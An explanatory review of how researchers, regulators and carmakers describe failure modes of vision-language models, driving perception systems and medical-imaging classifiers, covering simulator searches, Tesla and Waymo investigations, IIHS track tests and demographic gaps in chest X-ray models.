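Sonnet's result is the most informative. It usually gets these scenes right, and its failure rate more than quadrupled on combinations chosen for a different company's model. (Qwen's baseline is doubtful. The paper's main results put its failure rate on random combinations at 41.5%, not 26.8%, which would reduce the increase from about threefold to twofold.)

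Two of the combinations had failure rates of at least 50% on every model: a distant cone on a wet road, and far debris with a nearby container under cloud. Chaudhary and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a blind spot for distracting surroundings. But the models were also given the same question and scored with the same answer key. If the right option for a distant cone is badly worded, every model will tend to "fail" on it, regardless of what it detects in the scene. This objection is weak for the container, which is squarely in the lane within a few metres. Asking people the same question would show how much of the agreement between models comes from the test.

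Two models with the same failure rate may also be making different mistakes. One might brake too little where the other brakes too hard, so a developer would need the breakdown of answers before concluding that they have the same weakness.

No one seems to have published a rerun on the successors of these models. The abstract of *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models* on the ICML site covers the same two settings and gives no results for newer models. Chaudhary and colleagues say they informed the developers before publication, so the companies could have worked on exactly these scenes. Testing a new model on one of Gemini's old lists takes only 200 answers. Good results would show that the new model handles those ten combinations, but a new search could still find others that it fails on.

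### Rules for when a car detector fails

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach earlier in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They also described scenes in Scenic, but rendered them with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained SqueezeDet, a small network that draws boxes around cars, on 10,000 pictures from the game and then tested it. Kim, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) published a peer-reviewed version of the paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR.

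Revelio decides what to test next as the results come in. Kim and colleagues generated all their pictures first and looked for patterns afterwards. The procedure was:

1. Write a Scenic program for a traffic situation and generate 950 random pictures from it. The weather, time of day and each car's model, colour and position vary.
2. Mark each picture as correct or incorrect by comparing the detector's boxes with the true ones.
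3. Use standard software to find short rules that separate the incorrect pictures from the correct ones.
4. Add a failure rule to the Scenic program, generate 500 new pictures, and see whether the detector fails more often.

The last step, like Revelio's retest, is a test on new pictures. It matters because some rules that looked good on the old pictures failed it. In one situation, a version of the method produced a rule under which the detector erred on 9.9% of the new pictures, slightly less than the 10.4% without any rule.

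The table shows the best failure rule for each of the four situations.

| Situation | Conditions in the rule | Incorrect without the rule | Incorrect with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One car sticking out from a traffic island | within 8.84 m; model "Pranger"; on one side of a line on the map | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hiding another at a junction | nearer car within 11.3 m; after 7:30; any weather except "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
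| Three cars merging, with the sun rising ahead | "neutral" weather; before 8:00; limits on one car's direction and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Four cars, one of them switching lanes | three particular car models in particular places; three limits on colour | 10.4% | 57.3% |

In the first situation, Kim and colleagues also found a rule for success, which amounted to the car being more than about 11 metres away. It raised the share of correct pictures from 65.3% to 89.4%. They were surprised that the detector did worse on nearby cars, and they don't explain it. The finding still illustrates an advantage of their method, which chose the cut-off of 8.84 metres from the data. Revelio fixed "near" at 2–4 metres in advance, so its search could not have found a boundary at about nine metres.

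The rule for the merging cars is also easy to understand. It selects early mornings, and Kim and colleagues had picked the location so that the rising sun would shine into the camera. The colour limits are harder to interpret, and they dominate the rule for the four-car situation. If the game picks models and colours evenly, as the paper describes, only about one scene in 180,000 would meet all six of that rule's conditions, so the 950 original pictures almost certainly contained at most one. The software had generalised rather well from a statistical stand-in for the detector, since the failure rate rose more than fivefold, but a rule that applies this rarely is of little use to drivers.

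A high failure rate under a rule therefore says little about how many of the detector's failures the rule covers. The game has 14 car models, so the "Pranger" rule applies to at most one scene in 14. Even at a failure rate of 87.2%, those scenes can contribute only 6.2 of the 34.7 percentage points of error. More than four fifths of the failures in that situation must lie outside the rule. (Kim and colleagues list the rule's coverage of the original scenes as 69%, which can't be right if coverage has its usual meaning.)

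A picture counted as correct if its F1 score, which penalises both missed cars and false boxes, was above 0.8. A single missed or extra box makes a picture with one car incorrect, but the detector can miss one car out of four and still score 0.86. In the lane-switching situation, Kim and colleagues were most worried about two of the four cars, yet a picture in which the detector missed one of those two would still count as correct.

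The rule achieved the least in the second situation, where the vocabulary had no concept for pedestrians. The game kept adding unrequested pedestrians near the camera, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The software had no record of them, so no rule could include them.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the new pictures to retrain the detector, but they report no experiment in which they did so.

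### Children at a crossing

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues did retrain their detector in *From Failure to Alignment* (June 2026). They come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system has to do and under what assumptions. They built a simple automatic brake in CARLA. A YOLOv5 network looks for pedestrians, and an ordinary program brakes when a detected pedestrian is close enough. The requirement is that the car doesn't hit anybody.

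This is a better test of danger than Revelio's. The detector processes successive images as the car moves, so it has many chances to detect the pedestrian. A failure is a simulated collision or a late stop, so the test needs no answer key. Bennaceur and colleagues also discarded failures in conditions the system was never meant to handle, such as extreme fog.

They used an evolutionary search, which breeds new scenes from those that caused trouble, and then ran controlled experiments that changed one or two things at a time:

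- A baseline of 25 runs mixed different pedestrians, clothes, directions and places. The detector was unreliable for adults and children alike.
- With weather and clothing held fixed, it consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. It was much steadier with adults.
- Near and far crossings in both directions, with 15 runs for each arrangement and type of pedestrian, added a failure with an adult at short distance, possibly because of a cluttered background.
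- Changes in clothing, with 15 runs each for adults and children, caused at least one late stop for a brightly dressed adult. Children remained a problem.
- In 50% fog, with 5 runs for each type of pedestrian, the car missed the children every time and sometimes reacted late to adults.

Five misses in five runs is weak evidence, but the repeated failures across the other experiments make the case for "child" much stronger. "Child in fog" is not a minimal combination, because the detector already missed children in good weather. For the same reason, the fog runs can't show that fog made detecting children harder.

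Bennaceur and colleagues think the problem is that a child looks small in the picture. If so, "child" stands in for "small in the image", and the detector might also miss a distant adult. Whatever the cause, the weakness is specific to this detector rather than general to driving models. Revelio's vocabulary includes a child pedestrian, but the published lists of worst driving combinations include one only for Haiku, and only together with a bus stop.

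Bennaceur and colleagues then compared several repairs. A larger version of YOLOv5 was more accurate on a standard measure (0.55 instead of 0.47) but still braked too late at short distances. They attribute the late braking to the model's longer processing time per image (7.22 milliseconds instead of 5.62). That can hardly be the reason, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

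Retraining the detector on 1,000 labelled images of children cut collisions in the previously failing scenes from 100% to zero in normal weather, and the car also stopped every time in 50% fog. Retraining on 50 examples of failures made almost no difference. Changing how the car braked, instead of changing the detector, also helped. When the car began to brake gently at 30% confidence and braked fully only above 85%, it hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. A car that brakes on such weak evidence will presumably also brake for things that aren't there, which a collision count doesn't measure.

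The retraining images came from CARLA, the same simulator that ran the tests. The original detector was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, so it may have struggled to detect children partly because of how CARLA renders them. Retraining on more CARLA images of children would fix that problem but might do much less to help a detector recognize real children.

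## Driving on real roads

People who work on the safety of real cars also describe failures by the conditions in which they occur. But they usually start from a hazard or a crash, and they seldom have a failure rate.

### Triggering conditions

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. For example, its camera may work as intended and still give a poor picture in low sun. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases, while another standard covers broken parts and faulty software.

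ISO 21448 calls a system's weakness a "functional insufficiency", which is either a technical limit or a gap in the specification. A "triggering condition" is a specific condition of the situation that starts the dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is inaccurate recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. ISO doesn't specify that circumstance, but it could be a sign straight ahead of the car where the road bends.

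A triggering condition resembles a failure mode in this report's sense, with three differences. First, it must help cause the behaviour, and ISO calls it a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can. The cloud in "bus stop, cloudy" would not qualify if the model fails on bus stops in any weather. Second, it doesn't need a failure rate, so a condition that causes trouble once in a million encounters still counts. Third, it can include more than what a camera records at one moment. Several conditions can build up gradually, and one of them can be the driver's misuse, such as switching on a highway system in a town, where it doesn't react to a stop sign.

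Harm may require more than one triggering condition. In another of ISO's examples, one condition makes the car steer wrongly, and a second keeps the driver-monitoring camera from detecting an inattentive driver. The driver also has to be inattentive at that moment, because an attentive driver could correct the steering.

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for triggering conditions. But Wan (2025) argues that no mature method exists for finding them systematically (*Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, master's thesis).

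### The conditions a car is designed for

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. In ISO 34503, ISO (2023) provides a standard vocabulary for describing it, with three main groups:

- **Scenery:** fixed surroundings such as lanes, road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures.
- **Environmental conditions:** weather, particles in the air, lighting and data connections.
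- **Dynamic elements:** other road users and the vehicle itself.

An airport shuttle might be allowed to drive on two-lane roads in daylight, never in snow, and only below 40 kilometres per hour when it rains. ISO's format can express all of these rules because it allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. Revelio's sets of concepts have no equivalent of "never in snow". ISO also calls for objective boundaries, so the shuttle's operator should define rain by a measured amount.

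A list of failure modes can show where a system fails within its ODD, the conditions it is supposed to work in. If the shuttle often fails at roundabouts on two-lane roads in daylight, its developer has to fix the problem or exclude roundabouts from the ODD. A failure in snow matters only if the shuttle ends up in snow, which can happen. ISO warns that in practice no ODD covers everything a car will meet, so the car needs a way to detect that it has left its ODD and a safe manoeuvre for when it does.

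### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) centered on whether the car detects that conditions have become too difficult. FSD steers and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions, one of which killed a pedestrian.

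By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA then moved the case to the next stage, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, and listed six more incidents to examine. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect that the cameras have become unreliable and warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility with a vehicle ahead is the closest this case comes to a combination of concepts.

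A person can check for glare, fog or dust, but "reduced visibility" is less clear. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, defines it as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The definition depends partly on how well FSD performs, so if Tesla improved FSD until it could handle thin fog, thin fog would no longer count. A tester therefore couldn't use the term to pick out risky roads in advance, but could use "fog" with a stated density.

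The nine crashes also aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because a car that drives safely through fog doesn't generate a crash report. If cars using FSD had driven into strong glare nine million times, for example, nine crashes would be a failure rate of one in a million, far below Revelio's threshold of 60%.

The suspected defect could still reach that threshold. FSD might fail to detect most cases of poor visibility and rarely crash, because a crash also requires an obstacle and a driver who doesn't react in time.

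NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the missing figures, including the mileage in each driving mode, the distance at which FSD detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how often its visibility failsafes were right and wrong. NHTSA didn't ask for mileage by weather, so the mileage figures can't be used to calculate a crash rate for fog. The failsafe figures could show how often FSD overlooks poor visibility, if Tesla's test data are representative of the roads where its customers drive.

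Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. The analysis was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and Tesla doesn't appear to have issued a recall over visibility. It has updated the detection software, but by its own assessment the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the update. Tesla had claimed in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem.

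The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. Outsiders know even less, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal crash records.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

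On a test track, researchers can repeat the same conditions and count successes as well as failures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking systems this way. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothing meant to make pedestrians visible to drivers may hide them from some of these systems.

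The researchers drove three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing the track. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, or black trousers with a reflective jacket, according to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux. If the researchers tried every outfit at every light level, they tested 12 combinations per car. Two of the cars hit the dummy on most runs, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*.

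These tests come closer to the definition of a failure mode than the Tesla investigation does. The researchers chose the clothing and measured the light, so they knew which concepts were present. Hitting the dummy is clearly an error, and repeated runs give a failure rate for each combination.

Two cars hit the dummy on most runs overall, so a pedestrian in the dark may be enough to make them fail. "Reflective clothing" belongs in the description only if the same car does clearly better in the same light when the dummy wears plain black. The tests allow this comparison, and IIHS concluded that reflective material may make pedestrians harder for some systems to recognise.

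The repeated runs are weaker evidence of a consistent failure than twenty varied simulator pictures would be, because each run used a dummy on a track at one speed, and a high failure rate could depend on something about that setup. Data from real crashes support part of the finding. Earlier IIHS research found that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. Those figures cover many roads and pedestrians, but they can't isolate the effect of clothing.

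IIHS cannot order a recall. Its president, David Harkey, said some carmakers need to adjust their systems. The results apply to three 2023 cars, and later versions may behave differently.

### Waymo's gates and chains

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed a recall in May 2025 because its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that NHTSA had asked about and nine more that Waymo reported later. The 16 collisions took place between December 2022 and December 2024, and nobody was injured.

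The remedy was new software, which Waymo had installed on the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall. Waymo says the software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gives no figure. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the update, so that car could have had the old or the new software.

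People can easily check the concept "chain across the road". "Other gate-like roadway barriers" is vaguer, and two people might disagree about whether it includes a rope or a half-open fence. Waymo's recall lists the type of barrier as the only condition, without speed, light level or distance, although the collisions may have had more in common. The error is clear enough, but Waymo attributes it either to how the software detected the object or to how it responded, and lists the cause as "not reported".

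The recall form also gives the "estimated percentage with defect" as 100%. This means that all 1,212 recalled vehicles had the affected software, and is not a failure rate. To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how many gates and chains the cars had stopped for or driven around. Revelio's tests of simulated chain barriers do include the total number of encounters, but they measured the advice of general-purpose models, so they can't provide a failure rate for Waymo's software.

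### When conditions combine or change

Another recall names a real combination of two conditions, the type of road and the water on it, and also specifies the error. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on higher-speed roads the car may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. The car detects the hazard but reacts too weakly, which is the same kind of mistake as Gemini's advice to slow down for a cyclist a few metres away.

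Describing other failures takes more than a single picture. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which something temporarily hid an officer from the car. The car blog AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) adds from the filing that the car stopped when the officer signalled, passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it drove forward and hit another vehicle. A picture taken just before the car moved would show an apparently clear intersection, so a description of the failure has to include the earlier signal.

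On the same day, Waymo issued a recall because its cars may enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes how some had passed ramp-closure signs earlier in 2026. Waymo has stopped all freeway driving in the US while it works on a remedy, and California has barred its cars from freeways. In effect, Waymo has narrowed its operational design domain. Excluding only closed lanes wouldn't help if the cars can't reliably tell which lanes are closed.

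It is hard to judge a remedy without a failure rate, as Waymo's recall of robotaxis that passed stopped school buses shows. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations over about seven weeks and a software fix that reached every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked because most of the incidents came after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

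These later incidents show that the fix didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the failure rate. The incidents accumulated over about a year, and if Waymo's cars met many more school buses in that time, the failure rate per bus could have fallen while the number of incidents rose. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered before and after the update.

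### Crash reports and simulators

Driving on real roads can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list, such as a traffic officer hidden behind passing traffic. Crashes there also involve real cameras exposed to glare and drivers who may be looking at their phones, which a simulator reproduces only as well as its programmers have modelled them. Road records can also show how often people are hurt, which can't be learned from a simulated failure rate.

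In a simulator, the tester knows everything in the scene. ISO notes that a complete scene can be modelled only in simulation, because sensors and human drivers always have an incomplete view of the real one. After a crash on a real road, even basic facts can be uncertain. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators hadn't confirmed that it was active, so the crash may not have been an FSD failure.

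In a simulator, testers can also change one condition at a time and count every safe outcome, without endangering anyone. Investigators can't rerun a fatal crash without the fog, but they can take concepts such as fog from crash reports and test them elsewhere. For the Tesla case, a tester could drive a car using FSD towards a dummy vehicle on a track, twenty times in fog of a measured density and twenty times in clear air, and record when it brakes and when it warns the driver. These tests would give a failure rate for each condition, which the crash reports lack.

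## Kitchens, medical images and language

Few fields have a simulator like CARLA. Without one, testers have to get their inputs and correct answers in other ways, which affects what a failure rate means.

| Domain | Who chooses the concepts | Where the inputs come from | What decides the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated driving | researchers, before the test | a simulator | ranked rules |
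| Simulated kitchens | researchers, before the test | an image model | a library of safety rules |
| Medical images | whoever designed the records, or a radiologist | past patients | radiologists or their reports |
| Questions about photographs | researchers before the test, or a model after it | a model that writes questions | another model, sometimes with human help |

### Thirty-three kitchen concepts

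Revelio's kitchen vocabulary covers spills, sharp objects, chemicals, fire, electricity, hot surfaces, broken glass and people. Nine of the 33 concepts describe children in different situations, such as standing, running or walking barefoot near broken glass. Each concept is a phrase used to prompt the image model.

Unlike the driving concepts, none of these phrases gives a distance in numbers. A towel is "draped dangerously close to the gas flame", and how close that is depends on the image model. The word "dangerously" also puts the verdict in the description. If the image model drew the towel a safe distance from the flame, the rules would presumably still count it as a fire hazard, and a model that called it safe would be marked wrong.

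A concept's name can also be more specific than its phrase. "Child near microwave" and "child near pan" are separate concepts, but their phrases mention neither the microwave nor the pan. One describes a toddler "reaching toward a hot surface" and the other a toddler "touching toward a hot surface". Some combinations include both a standing toddler and a running child, so the image model could draw either one child or two.

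### Few failures, and many false alarms

Random search found almost no failure modes in the kitchens. Chaudhary and colleagues tested 1,600 random combinations across the eight set-ups, and only 12 reached the 60% threshold, compared with 218 in driving. None of the 12 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GLM-4.6V-Flash. The models were wrong on 0.7% to 3% of the pictures. At an error rate of 3%, a combination would get three wrong answers out of five by chance about once in 4,000 tries, so the 12 are probably not due to chance. They could still come from faulty pictures or debatable labels.

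Errors may have been so rare partly because of the questions. In one, the model has to look at the floor and judge whether there is a cut risk for the child, and a possible answer is a risk from broken glass. The question and answer together indicate where to look and what to look for. A household robot would have to notice the glass without being asked.

Guided search found more failure modes. Beam search had a higher share of failure modes than the Gaussian process in six of the eight set-ups. However, the failure modes it found were usually more alike, and in seven of the eight set-ups they held up less well on new images.

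The five worst combinations from each guided search make 80 in total. Of these, 19 include an upright glass and a standing toddler, and nine include a covered outlet and a running child. If a running child counts as harmless, at least 43 of the 80 contain only harmless things, such as a closed cabinet or a knife in its block. In those scenes, the model can only err by raising a false alarm.

The results for Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking suggest how these false alarms arise. Combinations with a standing toddler failed 15.8% of the time on average, but those that also had an upright glass failed 35.4% of the time. When the glass was tipped over instead, with water on the floor, the failure rate was zero. Perhaps Gemini tends to warn about any toddler near a glass, which is correct only when the glass has spilled. This explanation is incomplete, because combinations of an upright glass with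 the barefoot toddler also had a failure rate of zero. The questions may have differed, since Revelio chooses the question to fit the combination. The standing toddler's average is based on 38 combinations, and each of the other figures is based on between 7 and 13.

Models also missed real hazards. GLM missed an exposed outlet behind a coffee mug, and Gemini described the knives as put away but missed an open pair of scissors near a child. These errors are worse than false alarms, although a family may start to ignore a robot that warns them about every glass.

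Kitchen failures were also more specific to one model than driving failures. Chaudhary and colleagues gave the other four models the ten worst combinations that the Gaussian process found for medium-thinking Gemini. These models failed between 8.5% and 30.5% of the time, compared with 76% to 88% on the equivalent driving list. The main exception was the combination of an upright glass, a standing toddler and a closed cabinet, where every model usually failed.

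The same experiment shows that contradictory prompts alone can't explain Gemini's errors on its worst combinations from beam search. Those combinations put a toddler on a clean, dry floor in the same prompt as a puddle. But on that search's ten worst combinations, the other models' answers differed from what the rules expected at most 2.3% of the time.

### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Testers of medical models mostly work with images of past patients. They can't ask for twenty new X-rays of a rare condition, and the images come with whatever labels somebody recorded at the time. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and have different consequences for the patient. If a model does badly on one kind that nobody has labelled separately, its average score can hide the weakness. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem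 "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

Their best-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors usually treat with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. A radiologist looked through the errors of a classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the patient had a drain, and the researchers calculated the classifier's AUC for each group. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

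| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whom doctors had already treated. The classifier did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and have the most to gain from a diagnosis. (The figures are hard to reconcile. If all three used the same patients without the condition, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, or about 0.91.)

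"Collapsed lung, no chest drain" combines two concepts that any radiologist can check, and one of them is an absence. Unlike Revelio's combinations, it includes the correct answer, "collapsed lung", so a hospital can't use the full description to pick out risky X-rays before it has a diagnosis. It could still tell its radiologists not to rely on the classifier for patients without a drain.

A threshold of 60% would be far too lenient in medicine. In the same work, a model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of them overall but only 90% of the subtle ones. It missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures, which a hospital would want to know.

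### Three ways to find a hidden group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding hidden groups, which differ mainly in when somebody names the concepts.

- Experts can list the groups in advance and label the test images. This is how the researchers found the weakness on subtle fractures. It takes a lot of work and misses any group that the experts didn't think of.
- A person can study the model's errors and look for something they share, as the radiologist did with the drains. This needs no list, but the person has to notice the pattern, which is hard when the group is rare.
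- Software can sort the images into clusters, and a person can then look at the clusters with many errors. For collapsed lungs, only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of arms and hands, the same software barely separated the groups that the researchers knew about.

The X-rays of arms and hands also show that rare cases are not always hard. Metal hardware such as screws appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but the model's AUC for those was 0.98. For worn joints, which made up 43% of the abnormal images, it was 0.76. The original labels may partly explain the lower score, since they marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal. Training on such labels teaches a model to overlook worn joints, and if the test labels have the same gaps, some of its correct detections will count as errors.

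### Errors by age, sex and race

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations in patients' records in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports without separate labels for each disease. The largest of their five datasets had 357,167 images from Boston, along with each patient's sex, age and race. They mainly counted underdiagnosis, where the model classifies a sick person as healthy.

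Women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 had higher rates of underdiagnosis, and some combined groups, such as Black women, had even higher rates. The model underdiagnosed women aged 18 to 40 about 20 percentage points more often than women over 80. Both groups had more than 25,000 images, so chance can't explain the gap.

Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have fewer false alarms. The model may have learned that young patients are usually healthy, and may therefore classify them as sick only on stronger evidence. If so, using a different cut-off for each age group would narrow the gap in underdiagnosis, but only by causing more false alarms among healthy young people.

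The evidence is weaker for smaller groups. In a Spanish image collection, the model's miss rate for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck) differed by 100 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, so it missed every tube in one group and none in the other. But only 163 images showed such a tube, and if the patients in them had the same age distribution as the whole collection, about 14 of those images were from the younger group.

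Yang and colleagues also report that the model's gaps were larger than those of radiologists, whose readings they had for two collections. Only one of these collections includes patients' race, so the comparison by race used just 666 images from California. If these images had the same mix of patients as the full collection, about 36 showed Black patients and perhaps 15 showed Black women. A miss rate is calculated only from patients who have the disease, so the comparison for Black women probably used only a handful of X-rays.

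These concepts also do not clearly meet the requirement that a person can check them in the input. Three radiologists who tried to judge race from 480 X-rays did barely better than guessing. A simple classifier that used the model's internal features did much better, with an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. "Black woman under 40" is therefore a usable description only if the patient's record comes with the X-ray.

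### Running out of patients

Every added attribute splits the same patients into smaller groups. Of the 643 fractures in the hip data, 38 were subtle and 81 were in the neck of the thigh bone. If the two properties are unrelated, about five fractures had both, which is too few to measure a miss rate of 10%.

The software in *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures errors for one attribute at a time, because full combinations of attributes can contain too few examples. One of the paper's datasets has photographs of the retina with seven attributes, including age, camera, focus and lighting. Even with only two values each, seven attributes make 128 combinations, and most would have few patients or none. Measuring attributes separately, and ignoring groups that are still too small, gives steadier figures but could miss a model that fails only on blurred images from one camera.

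Records are often incomplete, so their software also predicts missing attributes from the image. It uses a small set of images with full records to estimate how reliable each prediction is. The tester then gets a probability that an image belongs to a group, instead of a definite yes or no.

Concepts can also come from the words in radiologists' reports. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, tested this idea by giving classifiers known weaknesses. They trained one to detect collapsed lungs using X-rays in which medical devices appeared mostly in patients without the condition, so it would presumably miss collapsed lungs in patients with devices. Their software grouped the test images and compared the reports of misclassified patients with those of correctly classified patients who had the same diagnosis.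 They repeated this 100 times with different samples.

The most distinctive words were consistently about devices, such as "tube" and "line", so the software identified the weakness correctly. It was worse at finding the right patients. When it used only images, about 57% of the ten most typical images in its best group had a device, compared with 47% of all the classifier's errors. Adding the images' technical records raised the share to 64%.

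In another test, the planted weakness was on X-rays taken from the front, and the most distinctive word was "portable". A radiologist would see the connection, because portable machines usually take that view, but a hospital that read "fails on portable X-rays" might replace its machines unnecessarily.

This method can use only what someone has written down. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that hospitals don't record. Software that suggests concepts also needs supervision. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes its method as working best when a person examines the concepts and runs experiments to confirm them.

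### Training a model to ask hard questions

With questions about photographs, testers can write as many new inputs as they like. The concepts are then often skills that a question requires, such as counting or reading signs, and not things in the picture. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained one vision-language model to find questions that another would get wrong. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and adjusts to get more reward. The photographs were 1,000 everyday scenes from the COCO collection. Each round works as follows:

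1. The questioner sees a photograph and writes two questions about it.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A third model, the verifier, judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct.
4. The questioner receives a reward for each question and adjusts.

The reward for a question is

*R* = *a* × (*d*<sub>meaning</sub> + *d*<sub>form</sub>) × *V* × (1 − *C*) − *b* × (1 − *V*).

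*V* is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, *C* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. The questioner gains only from a valid question that the target gets wrong, and it loses *b* for an invalid one. The two *d* terms reward variety. The first is larger when the question differs in meaning from earlier questions that the target got wrong on the same photograph. The second is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of recorded questions that start with the same two words, so the first "How many" question scores 1 and the tenth scores 0.1.

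Without the *d* terms, the target got 66.7% of valid questions wrong, but the questioner kept reusing a few kinds of question. With both terms, the questions covered more skills and the error rate fell to 47.6%, still well above the 32.2% for an untrained questioner.

Once the questions are written, a model lists the skills each one needs, software groups similar skills, and a language model names the groups to form the vocabulary. One question asks which traffic light is just left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, which takes several skills to answer. The trained questioner's questions covered 126 skills in total, and each question needed 3.3 on average.

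Jain and colleagues report that training produced thousands more distinct combinations of skills, but they give failure rates only for single skills. Many of the combinations probably appeared in only a few questions. The study therefore shows that the questioner can write complicated questions that the target often gets wrong, but not which combinations of skills consistently make it fail.

Some of these skills would also be hard for a person to check. Two people could probably agree on whether a question requires spotting damage, but they could disagree much more easily about whether it requires "hierarchical reasoning". Five people judged whether each question in a sample was valid and whether the answer was wrong, but not which skills the question needed. They agreed with the automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash, 80% of the time on validity and 75% of the time on answers. That is a lot of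 disagreement for a ground truth, though it doesn't necessarily favour the trained questioner over the others.

### What a list of weak skills depends on

A weakness profile is a list of skills with a model's failure rate on each. The rates depend on both the model and the questioner that wrote the questions. Jain and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B with two trained questioners, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

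| Skill | Failure rate, smaller questioner | Failure rate, larger questioner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which things are next to each other | 16.4% | 16.3% |
| Understanding user interfaces | 23.5% | 50.0% |
| Reading traffic signs | 40.7% | 59.0% |
| How connectors fit together | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| Recognising logos | 49.3% | 55.1% |
| All questions | 29.4% | 39.0% |

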